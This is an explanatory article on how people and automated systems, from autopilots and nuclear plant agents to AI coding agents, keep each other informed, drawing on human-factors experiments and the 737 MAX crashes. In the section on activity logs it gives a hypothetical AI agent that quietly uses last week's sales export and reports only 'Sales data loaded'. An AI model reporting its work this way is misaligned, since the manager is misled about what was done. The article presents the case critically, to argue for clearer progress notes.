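# How people and AI systems keep each other informed during shared tasks: status messages, stated intentions, explanations and alerts

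## What partners in a shared task need to know about each other

Automated systems do much of their work alongside people. An autopilot flies an airliner while two pilots set its targets and watch the instruments, and an AI agent rewrites part of a program while an engineer reviews the changes. The person has to know what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and needs a way to change that. The machine needs information about what the person is doing and wants. The messages between them range from a light on a panel to a written argument. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems) and in human-robot interaction have studied such messages for decades. Much of their theory comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of ordinary conversation between people.

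### Joint activity and interdependence

Clark treated a conversation as something two people do together, like playing a duet. Each has to follow the other while preparing a reply, and judge when to come in. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, applied this account to relay races, road traffic and the coaching of football teams, and then to automation. They define an activity as joint if the parties intend to work together and each one's actions depend on the other's over an extended series of steps. By this definition, two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end are working in parallel rather than jointly, as are two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms. Klein and colleagues caution that conversation is a limited model for joint activity. It follows no plan and has no leader, so it is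 a poor guide to work that depends on either, or on exact timing, as a relay handover does.

In Blocks World for Teams, a simple computer game that researchers in Delft and Florida built for experiments, two or more players search a set of rooms for coloured blocks and bring them to a drop zone in a fixed colour order. Any player can be a person or a program. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper, that they deliberately hid the blocks and the players from view. A player sees only the contents of the room it is in, so the team has to coordinate through a chat window. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a review of such test environments, notes that a player could probably finish the task alone but that players would finish it more efficiently together.

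In one variant of the game, blue blocks are so heavy that a player cannot carry one and open the door as well, so a second player has to hold the door. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage the dependencies in their joint activity, and they distinguish two kinds. Required (or "hard") interdependence arises when one party lacks something the task demands, such as a skill, a piece of knowledge, time or battery charge, or a second player to hold the door for a blue block. Optional (or "soft") interdependence arises when a party could manage alone but would do better with help, as in the ordinary version of the game that *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* describes. There, a player who reports that room 3 is empty saves the others a trip. Johnson and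 colleagues give everyday examples, such as telling a partner that you are running late or that it has started to rain. Their impression, which they do not back with measurements, is that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle these optional exchanges.

Each such relationship creates new needs for information. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way must also be able to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, at the door of room 1, the carrier has to know that the helper has arrived, and the helper has to know when the carrier is out and the door can close.

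### Common ground

Partners use what they already share to interpret each other's messages. Clark's encyclopedia entry *Common Ground* (2025) defines common ground as everything that the members of a group take themselves to share, whether they know, believe, perceive or merely assume it. A belief is common ground only if each member also takes the others to hold it. For example, to meet at the British Museum at noon, Ken and Maggy must each expect the meeting and believe that the other expects it.

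Many theorists spell this out as an endless list. A proposition *p* is common ground if everyone has information that *p*, everyone has information that everyone has information that *p*, and so on. No mind could check such a list. For two people the first four lines already contain 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 separate propositions, and for ten people more than 11,000. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a finite alternative, in which everything rests on a piece of shared evidence, *b*. In Clark's wording of it, *p* is common ground for a group if and only if:

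1. each member has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to each member that every member has information that *b* holds;
3. *b* indicates to each member that *p*.

A spoken agreement can make a fact common knowledge between partners, and so can a line in a chat window that all players know the others read. If two players have each walked past the blue block in room 1, both know where it is, but neither can count on the other knowing. Once one of them posts the location in the chat, they can make plans that rely on both of them knowing it.

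People also miss or misunderstand messages, so they check for this as they talk, a process that Clark calls grounding. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. Unsure of the phrase, she repeats it as a question, he confirms it, and then she answers. People stop checking when they have established a thing "well enough for current purposes". They check more carefully when more is at stake, so parties to a contract go over the wording where friends chatting would settle for a nod.

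Clark doubts that artificial agents can do this as people do. A chatbot has no biography to share and belongs to no profession or town, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether to talk to it about leptons as they would to a colleague. Current language models can discuss leptons at length, but the physicist must still decide what is safe to assume about the machine, which is much quicker to judge from a colleague's job title than from a chatbot's fluent prose.

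### Four requirements, and the pilots' questions

Common ground is one of four things that Klein and colleagues require of partners. Another is a usually tacit agreement to work together, which they call the Basic Compact. It commits the partners to give up some short-term goals of their own, repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and give notice before they drop out. The partners must also be mutually predictable, meaning that each can foresee what the other will do, and how long it will take, well enough to plan. And they must be mutually directable, so that each can redirect the other as conditions change.

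A convoy of two cars shows what happens without the agreement. Bob does not know the way home from a party, and a third person tells Alice that Bob will follow her car. Bob never hears whether she agreed. Both drivers then act sensibly on what they know. When Alice turns down a series of side streets, Bob concludes that she is lost and drives off, and she circles back to look for him.

Aviation researchers arrived at similar requirements by watching crews struggle with new equipment. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, trace four questions,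 which pilots still ask, to Wiener's cockpit observations: what the automation is doing now, why, how the aircraft got into this state, and what will come next.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, pulling back on the control column stops a faulty autopilot from trimming the nose down, but it does not stop MCAS, an automatic function that Boeing added to the MAX. A designer who knows the full logic can predict the aircraft's behaviour in both cases, but a pilot who does not know which system is acting cannot. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in 2018, did not know that MCAS existed.

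Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduced the pilots' complaints to two properties that designers should build in from the start. Users need to be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a reason to intervene. They argue that many automated systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate badly.

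### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues made prediction a property of its own, which gives the three terms that researchers now use widely.

*Observability* means letting others see the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings. It also includes the ability to notice and interpret the signals others send. *Predictability* means acting predictably enough that others can rely on one's actions when considering their own. *Directability* means being able to direct others' behaviour and to take direction from them. Johnson and colleagues count commands, role assignments and suggestions as direction, along with warnings that the sender expects to change what the receiver does.

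All three requirements apply to both the person and the machine. A machine that has an excellent status display but cannot detect that its operator is busy meets only half of the observability requirement.

The three terms also bring order to an older list. In 2004 Klein and several co-authors set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player", and Johnson and colleagues sort eight of them under their own headings:

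| Property | Challenges that it takes in |
|---|---|
| Observability | Revealing status and intentions; interpreting signals; managing attention |
| Predictability | Agreeing to work together; having adequate models of the partners; being mutually predictable |
| Directability | Being directable; negotiating goals |

Of the remaining two, they regard a collaborative approach to planning as part of all their work. They do not directly address the other, the effort of coordination. This is a real omission, since every message takes time to send and attention to read.

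*Coactive Design* recognises that a partner can share too much. It advises designers to provide enough of the three properties to support the relationships that the task needs, rather than as much or as little as possible. The paper's method for working out that level is also called Coactive Design. A shorter paper on the same framework, *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, divides the designer's problem into three questions: what information the partners need to share, who needs it from whom, and when it is relevant. For the player holding the door, the room number and the moment of release are relevant, but a list of every room the carrier has searched is not. That list would be useful to a player who is still looking for the next block.

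### The kinds of message

The door-holding game is small enough to show the main kinds of message side by side.

| Message | Kind | What the partner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "I am holding the blue block" | Status message | Stop searching for a blue block |
| "I will deliver it next" | Stated intention | Start on the colour that follows |
| "Because it is next in the order" | Explanation | Check the reason, and object if the order is wrong |
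| "I need help at room 1" | Alert, here a request for attention | Break off and go to the door |
| "Leave that one" | Direction | Put the block down, or not pick it up |

A status message describes the present and leaves the partner to infer the rest. For example, a player who reports holding the blue block might be about to deliver it or might be stuck behind a door. A stated intention removes the need to guess, but it can turn out false if the plan changes, and the sender should then correct it. An explanation gives the partner grounds for judging whether the action is right, which neither a status message nor a stated intention does.

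The categories overlap in practice. "I need help at room 1" reports a state and also asks someone to change what they are doing. "Leave that one" works only if both players have the same block in mind, so even a short command depends on common ground. Questions also belong in the list, because a player who is unsure which block to fetch can ask. Where partners can see each other, movement may replace words. A robot that turns early towards room 1 lets an observer work out its goal before it arrives.

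### How researchers measure success

Completion time is the simplest measure of whether a message helped, and researchers usually record errors too. They also measure situation awareness, which is how well a person perceives what is happening, understands it and predicts what comes next. Some ask people to rate their own awareness, but factual questions about the task give firmer evidence because researchers can check the answers. Other measures are workload, which is the effort that the task and the partner demand, and trust, which is the person's willingness to rely on the machine. Studies often measure trust with a questionnaire.

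These measures can conflict, as they did when Johnson and colleagues had 24 Delft students play the block game with an artificial partner. Each participant played at four levels of autonomy, from the lowest, where the person made every decision and started every action for the partner, to the highest, where the partner decided everything for itself. At full autonomy, participants gave the fewest commands and the partner spent the least time idle. Participants ranked this level the least demanding, but also the worst for knowing what the partner was doing and would do next. Five of the experiment's ten missing blocks were lost at this level, and the person found a doorway blocked by the partner far more often. Ten lost blocks are too few to prove much, but the blocked doorways also suggest that the two players had lost track of each other.

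Full autonomy was best for workload, but participants preferred the level just below it, at which the partner chose which room to search and the person decided which block to go for. About 63% thought this team had performed best, although completion times did not differ significantly between the four levels (p = 0.20).

The artificial partner in that experiment was designed to make no mistakes, so participants never had to decide whether to believe it. When a machine's advice may be wrong, researchers need to count two kinds of success. A hit occurs when a person accepts correct advice, and a correct rejection occurs when a person refuses wrong advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice.

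Suppose a machine gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. One person accepts 70 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, making 85 correct decisions. The designers then add explanations so convincing that this person accepts every recommendation. Correct decisions fall to 80, and cases of overreliance rise from 5 to 20, although trust has gone up and satisfaction most likely has too. The same explanations would raise correct decisions from 55 to 80 for a more suspicious person, who had accepted only 40 of the right recommendations and rejected 15 of the wrong ones. A researcher could not tell from the final trust ratings alone which person the explanations had helped.

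## Reporting what the machine is doing now

When ice forms on one wing of an aircraft, that wing loses lift and the aircraft starts to roll towards it. An autopilot set to keep the wings level counters the roll with the ailerons, the hinged surfaces near the wingtips, and corrects harder as more ice builds up. Meanwhile, the pilots see normal, level flight on the chosen heading. Eventually the autopilot can correct no further and disconnects, and the pilots, who may not yet know about the ice, suddenly have to control an aircraft that is rolling to one side.

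A failing engine can cause the same problem. As its thrust falls, the engines on the other side swing the nose round, and an autopilot can hold the aircraft steady for some time before it reaches the limit of its control. A pilot flying by hand would notice having to push harder and harder to stay on course. The autopilot takes over that effort, so the better it compensates, the fewer signs of the failure the crew gets.

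Suppose that an autopilot can turn the control wheel by up to 20 degrees, and that ice building up on the aircraft forces it to turn the wheel two degrees further every minute. After five minutes it has used half of that range, and after ten it reaches the limit and disconnects. An "autopilot on" light would stay correctly lit for those ten minutes without warning the pilots. A gauge showing how far the autopilot is turning the wheel would reveal the problem within a few minutes, if someone looked at it.

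### From the machine's state to the person's understanding

A status message works only if the system registers its own state correctly and the interface displays the part that matters. The person then has to notice the display and work out what it means for the task.

A status display can fail to keep people informed in several ways. If a lamp lights up whenever a controller orders a valve to close, operators learn only that the order was given, and the valve may still be open. Designers may also choose the wrong thing to display, as with the light that indicates only that the autopilot is on. Even when a display is complete and accurate, a pilot may be looking elsewhere, or may read the name of a mode without remembering how the aircraft behaves in it.

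These failures need different repairs, so it is worth finding out which one occurred before adding another indicator.

### A function that crews could not see

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, used accident investigators' reports and US congressional hearings to explain what followed. The new engine position made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply during take-off and risk a stall. Training pilots on a new type is expensive, and Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added MCAS, the function that the Lion Air crew did not know existed. When a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the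 tail to push the nose down.

The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 and, less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 killed 346 people. On both flights, false sensor readings indicated a steep climb that was not happening, and MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. The pilots had to counter this by trimming the stabiliser themselves, but no indication in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause.

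The designers had left the message out. Early documents show that Boeing considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure. It later came to regard MCAS as part of the speed trim system and merged the light with that system's failure light. Skraaning and colleagues note that the proposed light would not have come on merely because MCAS was active. This matters because in both accidents MCAS did what its designers had programmed it to do with the data it received. The crews needed to know that MCAS was moving the stabiliser, and a failure light would not have told them that.

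Boeing also had regulatory reasons to say little about MCAS. Minutes of a company meeting recorded a concern that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Emails contained requests to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and pilot training. By some accounts, Boeing first told pilots about MCAS after the Lion Air crash.

Even so, Skraaning and colleagues do not recommend that designers display everything, because they expect that full disclosure of how advanced automation works would almost certainly overload operators. Their example of a function that works well unseen is electronic stability control, which corrects a car's loss of grip during braking and steering and saves thousands of lives a year. They speculate that MCAS might also have run safely in the background if it had used several sensors that agreed, and if airlines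 had maintained them better. But drivers rarely have to take over from stability control or work against it. The case for showing what the automation is doing is much stronger where a person may have to do either, as in the iced aircraft and the 737 MAX.

Most of the evidence on status displays comes from simulators, and accounts of real crews are scarce. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, a later article on the same crashes, observes that researchers have offered definitions, models and experiments but few reflections on operational experience.

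### Mode confusion on the flight deck

A modern flight guidance system typically has more than 20 modes, and the same control can have different effects in different modes. Suppose one knob sets an angle of descent in one mode and a rate of descent in another, and the pilot dials in 33. In the angle mode the aircraft descends at 3.3 degrees, which at an approach speed of 140 knots is about 800 feet a minute. In the rate mode it descends at 3,300 feet a minute. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes the machine is in one mode while it is in another, and so misreads its behaviour or gives it the wrong command.

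Pilots can become confused about the current mode without having touched anything, because some modes change automatically, for instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude. The cockpit layout adds to the difficulty because pilots select modes on a control panel, but the active mode appears elsewhere, usually as an abbreviation at the top of the main flight display. A pilot who checks only the panel sees the mode they selected, which may not be the active one.

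Researchers studied how monitoring breaks down by having 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator, with several events that made the automation hard to manage. They tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their actions and examined their understanding of the modes. Pilots watched basic flight information much more than the mode display. They frequently failed to verify modes they had selected, and frequently missed automatic mode changes. In other cases they looked at the display but did not work out what the new mode meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these problems partly to automation that was hard to observe and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of complex modes. In a separate eye-tracking experiment, crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and again relied little on the mode display.

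A pilot who never looks at the display might benefit from a more noticeable signal, such as a vibration or a movement at the edge of vision. That would do little for a pilot who saw an abbreviation on the display but misunderstood it, and who needs better training or a display that is easier to interpret.

Not all of this is carelessness. For most of a flight the mode display confirms what the crew already expects, whereas speed and altitude show directly whether the aircraft is safe. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe a more general problem: the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Watching the flight instruments does not fully make up for overlooking the mode display. Two modes can produce the same speed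 and altitude for several minutes, so the instruments may not reveal the wrong mode until the aircraft starts doing something the pilots did not intend.

### Partly automated cars

Drivers deal with fewer modes than pilots but have far less training. In a common form of partial automation, adaptive cruise control regulates speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, while a second function keeps the car in the centre of its lane. The driver has to supervise both. On a sharp bend, the lane function can reach its limit and switch off while the cruise control stays on. The driver must then steer but need not control the speed. A driver who thinks both functions are still on may leave the lane, and one who thinks both are off may brake unnecessarily.

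Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested whether a richer interface would help. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used a simulator in three sessions over three weeks. The automation could drop out on bends, in traffic jams, in fog and where road markings had worn away. One group had a basic visual display, while the other had an interface that combined sounds, feedback through the steering wheel and an indicator, visible in peripheral vision, of how close the automation was to its limits.

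The indicator relies on the car already having the information it needs to predict some of its own failures. On a bend, sideways acceleration equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the bend. A car at 90 km/h travels at 25 metres per second, so on a bend with a radius of 250 metres its sideways acceleration is 625 / 250 = 2.5 m/s². If the lane function could cope with at most 3 m/s², this bend would use 83% of its capacity. A bend with a radius of 200 metres would need about 3.1 m/s², and the function would drop out. An on/off light would look the same on both bends until the function dropped out. The proximity indicator would show the driver how close the function was to its limit, which is the kind of information the pilots of the iced aircraft lacked.

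Monsaingeon and colleagues assessed drivers' mode awareness from their driving, eye movements and answers about how the automation worked. The richer interface directed attention more appropriately and improved mode awareness, but the effects depended on the situation. Drivers also learned more about the automation's limits, but did not necessarily drive better when it disengaged. This is plausible because a driver can know that fog blinds the sensors and still be slow to take control.

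Trust in the automation also rose, as the researchers had predicted, but that alone does not show that the drivers relied on it more wisely. The experiment cannot show which part of the interface was responsible, because one group received all the additions together. The researchers also selected people with a positive attitude to automation and explained the system to them beforehand, so the participants may have been easier to help than most drivers.

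Another approach is to state in words which part of the job the machine can still do. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe experiments with drones that could send messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Participants who received information about the drones' capabilities had better situation awareness and a lower workload, and there was some evidence that they started evasive manoeuvres sooner. Such a message reports a partial failure and divides up the work, so the operator has less to infer than from a mode name.

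### Three experiments with nuclear operators

Most transparency experiments use students or other volunteers, but Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson ran three with licensed nuclear control-room operators. The results differed sharply depending on what the automation did. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise all three experiments.

In two of the experiments, the automation controlled individual components of the plant, and the operators ran the plant and dealt with disturbances. The more transparent design showed the automation's actions next to the component they affected. The operators also had dedicated displays for examining controllers and automatic programs in detail, and received visual and verbal information about the automation's activities.

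The remaining experiment, in 2009, gave an automatic agent control of the whole plant. Johnsen (2011), in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, the record of a Norwegian forum on human factors, reproduces Jamieson's slides on the experiment's design. The agent's task was to bring the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power. If a problem arose, the agent paused and held the plant in its current state until an operator dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue". In one example, the agent is waiting because of a seal steam fault. Separate displays showed the agent's planned activities, current step, alarms and past actions. Without those displays, operators had to use temperatures, pressures and other plant readings to infer the agent's progress.

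| Measure | Automated components, with status beside them | Whole-plant agent, with status on separate displays |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better in one experiment, no difference in the other | No difference |
| Perceived workload | Lower | No difference |
| Response to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Completion of the task | Better | No difference |
| Detection of abnormal readings | Better | Worse |
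| Checks of system information | Better | Fewer |

The gain in situation awareness appeared when verbal messages reported what equipment had failed and why, but not when they reported only what had failed. People rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, and van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that these ratings reflect confidence more than actual awareness. The faster responses and better detection are firmer evidence that the component displays helped.

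It is harder to say why the whole-plant displays did not. Skraaning and colleagues write that the 2009 experiment demonstrated overload and distraction. Van de Merwe and colleagues similarly suggest that operators may have lacked the capacity to watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

Overload fits the evidence poorly, since operators did not report a higher workload with the extra displays, though they may have kept their effort constant by checking less. Distraction fits better, because looking at the agent's displays takes time away from watching the plant without necessarily feeling like harder work. But the component experiments also included dedicated displays, and performance improved there, so a separate display is not harmful in itself. The information beside the components may explain the improvement,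 since operators could take it in while doing their main job.

A third possibility is that operators may have felt less need to check because they trusted the automation more. Jamieson's slides report that the whole-plant displays increased this trust. It had some basis, since the agent did part of the basic monitoring itself while the plant was in a normal state. The slides also report that operators generally liked the design and found that it gave a good overview, even though they detected fewer abnormal readings with it.

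The operators had probably not lost touch with the plant altogether. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, went back to the 2009 data to look for moments when this had happened. They used performance data, video, simulator logs, interviews and the judgement of a process expert who had marked when crews seemed to drop out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators had stayed in the loop, and then had experts examine the 17. The researchers did not find the decline in performance they had expected from such a high level of automation.

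Jamieson and Skraaning call the 2009 study a "complicated experiment". It varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity as well as transparency. The operators had also never worked with automation that actively controlled a whole plant, and might have used the displays better with practice. A cleaner test would keep the same agent and information and change only where the information appeared. Tracking the operators' eyes would help separate distraction from trust. Until someone runs that test, distraction and increased trust both remain credible explanations, and both may well have contributed.

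Meanwhile, designers can reasonably put status information where people already look while working, and test whether people still notice faults in the process after a new display is added.

### Activity logs and progress notes

An AI agent that rewrites software or compiles a report may take hundreds of steps without help. People usually follow its work through an activity log or progress notes. The log lists the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the results. It tends to be complete but tedious to read. Progress notes are short summaries that the model writes in ordinary language. They are easy to read, but they can leave out or misstate what the agent did.

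Language-model agents can also work around a problem without telling the user. Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare this week's sales across 40 shops. The agent cannot connect to the live database, so it uses an export from the previous week. The finished table looks normal. The progress note reads "Sales data loaded", which is true but omits the failed connection, and the manager is unlikely to notice that failure on line 212 of a 600-line log. A better note would read "Live database unavailable, using last week's export". It would be most useful at the top of the table, where the manager is going to look anyway.

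This advice is based on the nuclear experiments, in which status shown beside the components helped and a set of separate displays did not. For a programmer, the equivalent would be a note next to the changed lines of code, perhaps with the full log one click away. Longer messages may also increase workload. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues review, people supervising a robot on a track had a higher workload when its messages contained more text, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

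Pilots and plant operators, though, watch a process as it unfolds and may have seconds or minutes to step in. Someone supervising a software agent often comes back an hour later and has to reconstruct what happened. A searchable history may be worth more to that supervisor than it was to the nuclear operators, who had one and detected fewer deviations. Results from cockpits and control rooms cannot show whether people read agents' logs, or whether those who do catch errors sooner. An experimenter could test this by planting a fault like the outdated export in an agent's work, then giving one group the full log, another the progress note and a third a remark beside the affected figures. The experimenter would record how many people in each group found the fault and how long they took.

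## Announcing the next action

Suppose two players in Blocks World for Teams have each just delivered a block, and the next colour in the order is red. Neither knows where a red block is, so both set off for room 4, the nearest unsearched room. In most versions of the game, a room holds only one player at a time, so the slower player waits at the door and then repeats the other's search. If the faster player had written "I'll search room 4" before leaving, the slower one could have gone to room 5 instead.

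Announcements also help when players depend on each other. A player who says "I'll fetch the blue block from room 1 next" gives a helper time to reach the door. Without the announcement, the player has to find the block, ask for help and wait until someone arrives.

An announcement works only if the sender has decided what to do and says so before the partner commits to an action. The partner must read the message, believe it and have something else useful to do. The sender must then keep to the plan or withdraw it. Two players may also announce the same room at the same moment, so a team needs a rule about who gives way.

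### Intentions and facts about the world

A player who reports a fact, such as "Room 4 holds a red block", saves the others a search, and the report stays true until somebody takes the block. But it doesn't specify who will fetch the block, so two free players who read it may both set off for room 4. If the player instead announces an action, such as "I'm fetching the red block from room 4", the others know to do something else.

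In Clark's terms, the fact gives the players common ground about the room, while the intention gives them common ground about who is doing what. If the sender changes their mind without saying so, a partner who relied on the intention may leave the red block where it is, believing that someone else will deal with it.

### What an announcement is worth

As a rough rule, an announcement is worth sending when it is expected to save more time than the partner spends reading it. The expected saving is the chance that the partners would otherwise clash, multiplied by the time they would lose in a clash.

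Suppose partners lose 20 seconds when they choose the same room, and an announcement takes 3 seconds to read. If they would otherwise clash one time in three, announcing saves an average of 20 / 3, or about 7 seconds, for a net gain of nearly 4 seconds. If they would clash only one time in twenty, it saves an average of 1 second but takes 3 to read, so the team is faster without it. The break-even clash rate is 3 / 20, or 15%.

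This assumes that the partner has to stop work to read and always acts on the message. A player who can read while walking between rooms loses almost no time. The time a clash would waste matters as much as its likelihood. If an engineer and an AI agent would waste an hour by both rewriting the same part of a program, a 1% chance of that justifies an announcement that takes up to 36 seconds to read. Between two pieces of software, reading takes practically no time, so nearly any risk of a clash justifies a message. Results from software-only teams therefore do not carry over directly to teams that include people.

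### A partner that kept its plans to itself

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) describe Delft students playing with a software partner at four levels of autonomy. The partner reported when it had completed a task but announced nothing in advance, because the researchers had deliberately left out all other support for coordination. They expected that giving the partner more autonomy would reduce the person's workload but make the partner harder to follow, and that beyond some point this difficulty would outweigh the reduction in workload.

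Below full autonomy, the person knew which block the partner was going for because they had chosen it themselves. Almost all the time the two players spent holding blocks of the same colour was at full autonomy. One of the two blocks was then useless, because the order contained each colour only once.

Johnson and colleagues give 30 seconds of redundant activity as an example of the time wasted by such an error. Completion times varied from run to run by about 160 seconds, and the researchers think this variation hid the time lost to poor coordination. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation of a single run and the runs are independent, the average difference between two levels for 24 people has a standard error of about 46 seconds (160 × √2 / √24), so the experiment could easily miss a real loss of 30 seconds. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 450 participants.

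The researchers also point out that for 83% of participants, full autonomy was not the fastest of the four levels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if all four levels were equally fast, chance alone would produce 75%.

The duplicated blocks are better evidence because they show directly what went wrong. However, the partner did not announce its choices at any of the four levels, so the experiment shows a problem that announcements should solve but does not test whether they do.

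### Adding the reason to the destination

In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues had 16 people play the game twice with a software partner, with six blocks of different colours to deliver each time. In both games the partner reported what it saw, such as an empty room, and what it was doing, as in "I'm going to Room C1". In one game it also gave the goal of each action, for example "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block". It sent messages equally often in both games, but the messages with goals were longer.

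The teams took 596 seconds on average with the goals and 593 seconds without them (p = 0.95). Participants nevertheless felt better informed with the goals. Their agreement that they had a good idea of what the partner was doing rose significantly, from 5.1 to 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 16 participants, 15 thought the amount of information was about right with the goals, while ten thought it was too little without them. Participants said they understood the partner's reasons hardly any better, although the researchers had added those reasons.

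The null result is only weak evidence about whether announcing intentions speeds up a team, because the partner announced its destination in both games. The destination is what stops two players from choosing the same room. The partner also stayed away from any room or block that the person had claimed. Adding the goal did give the person a little more notice. A person who reads that the partner is going to room C2 to deliver a light green block can forget about that colour at once, rather than when the partner picks the block up. The null result therefore concerns the value of this extra notice and of the reason itself.

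Harbers and colleagues suggest five explanations:

- Reading the longer messages may have cost as much time as they saved.
- Participants may have assumed from the start that the partner would cooperate, so they had little to learn from its reasons.
- Luck and mistakes may have hidden the effect. Some participants confused yellow with light green, which caused serious delays.
- The task may have been so simple that the reasons were obvious from the actions.
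- Goals may have been the wrong thing to explain, and information about the partner's strategy might have helped more.

We can test the first of these explanations with the calculation above. Suppose the partner gave 20 reasons in a game, each adding one second of reading, for a total of 20 seconds. The team would recover that time if the reasons prevented one 20-second clash, or one clash per 20 messages. That rate is believable for a team whose members already knew each other's destinations, so the explanation could be right.

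However, this explanation requires two amounts to match by coincidence, and both may have been close to zero. The avatars moved slowly so that players would have time to read, and the destinations had probably prevented most clashes already. Harbers and colleagues note, however, that players sometimes had to do several things at once despite the slow pace. They did not measure reading time or count clashes, either of which would help settle the question.

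The comparison was also imprecise. The spread of completion times implies a margin of error of about 75 seconds either way, if a participant's two games are treated as independent. The goals could therefore have shortened or lengthened a game by a minute without the experiment detecting it. Harbers and colleagues doubt that more participants would soon have produced a significant difference, because the two averages were so close. But with a margin this wide, close averages can easily arise by chance.

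A later bachelor's project somewhat supports the idea that the task was too simple. In *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) paired each of 27 people with one of four versions of a software partner, then paused the game at set moments and asked what the partner would do next.

| What the partner shared | Correct predictions | Average completion time, in steps of the game clock |
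|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | 82% | 734 |
| Its actions | 89% | 766 |
| Facts and actions | 85% | 738 |
| Facts, actions and explanations | 89% | 920 |

The differences in prediction were not significant. Participants could often predict the partner's actions before it had shared anything, and announcing an action they already expect doesn't prevent clashes. The teams that received everything took 25% longer than those that received only facts, possibly because they had more to read. But each group had only six or seven members, most of them students who knew the experimenter, and times within the slowest group varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

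### A block that needs two players

Researchers added the heavy blue blocks because they suspected that the ordinary game required too little coordination for messages to matter. They first ran 360 games with teams of two software players on three maps, one of which had no heavy blocks. In every game, a player who found a heavy block asked for help. Apart from these requests, the players shared facts about the world, goals, both or neither, depending on the game. In a goal message, a player told the others that it was about to deliver a particular block or had just delivered it.

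Sharing goals shortened the games far more than sharing facts did, especially on a map with many heavy blocks. Sharing both was only slightly better than sharing goals alone. The main benefit came from less duplicated work. As soon as a player announced that it had the block for the current place in the order, its teammate moved on to the next block.

Twelve people then joined teams with software players on the heavy-block map. Each played three games, with a different filter on the messages each time:

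| Messages the person received | Average completion time |
|---|---|
| Everything the software players shared with each other | 4.92 minutes |
| Only information that would change the person's own goals | 4.36 minutes |
| Only news that a block had reached the drop zone | 4.72 minutes |

With the selected messages, teams finished about 34 seconds sooner than with the full stream, a significant difference. They also finished about 22 seconds sooner than with delivery news alone, but that difference was not significant. So for teams that include people, the experiment is stronger evidence for leaving messages out than for announcing goals.

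The results fit the idea that extra messages slow people down because they take time to read. At 3 seconds each, 11 unneeded messages would account for nearly all of the 34 seconds. The software players, which did not have to read, did no worse when they received facts as well as goals.

### When facts help more than intentions

Singh, Sonenberg and Miller (2016), in *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks*, asked whether the best information to share depends on how closely the players' work is linked. They ran 1,440 games with six blocks to deliver. All the players were software, and they shared intentions, facts about the world, or both.

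In the most loosely linked task, one side of the team delivered the first three blocks and the other side delivered the last three. In a more closely linked task, the two sides took turns. In the most closely linked task, some blocks were so heavy that two players had to lift them together, and any player could collect any colour.

With two players, sharing facts helped significantly more than sharing intentions in the loosely linked task. The advantage was smaller when the players took turns, and in the task with joint lifting, sharing intentions helped more. A plausible reason is that when each player has three blocks of its own, neither will take the other's, so announcing intentions prevents few clashes, but being told where a block is still saves a search.

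With four players, facts no longer had a significant advantage, even in the loosely linked task. Two players now shared each half of the order and could go for the same block. This suggests that the important question for a designer is how often partners might choose the same thing, which depends on team size as well as the task. Singh and colleagues think that team composition may also help explain why earlier studies disagreed, with one finding that intentions helped more in sequential tasks and another favouring facts.

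It is less clear whether joint lifting itself made sharing intentions valuable. Singh and colleagues also let players in that task deliver blocks in any order, which gave them more opportunities to choose the same block. Either feature could explain the result.

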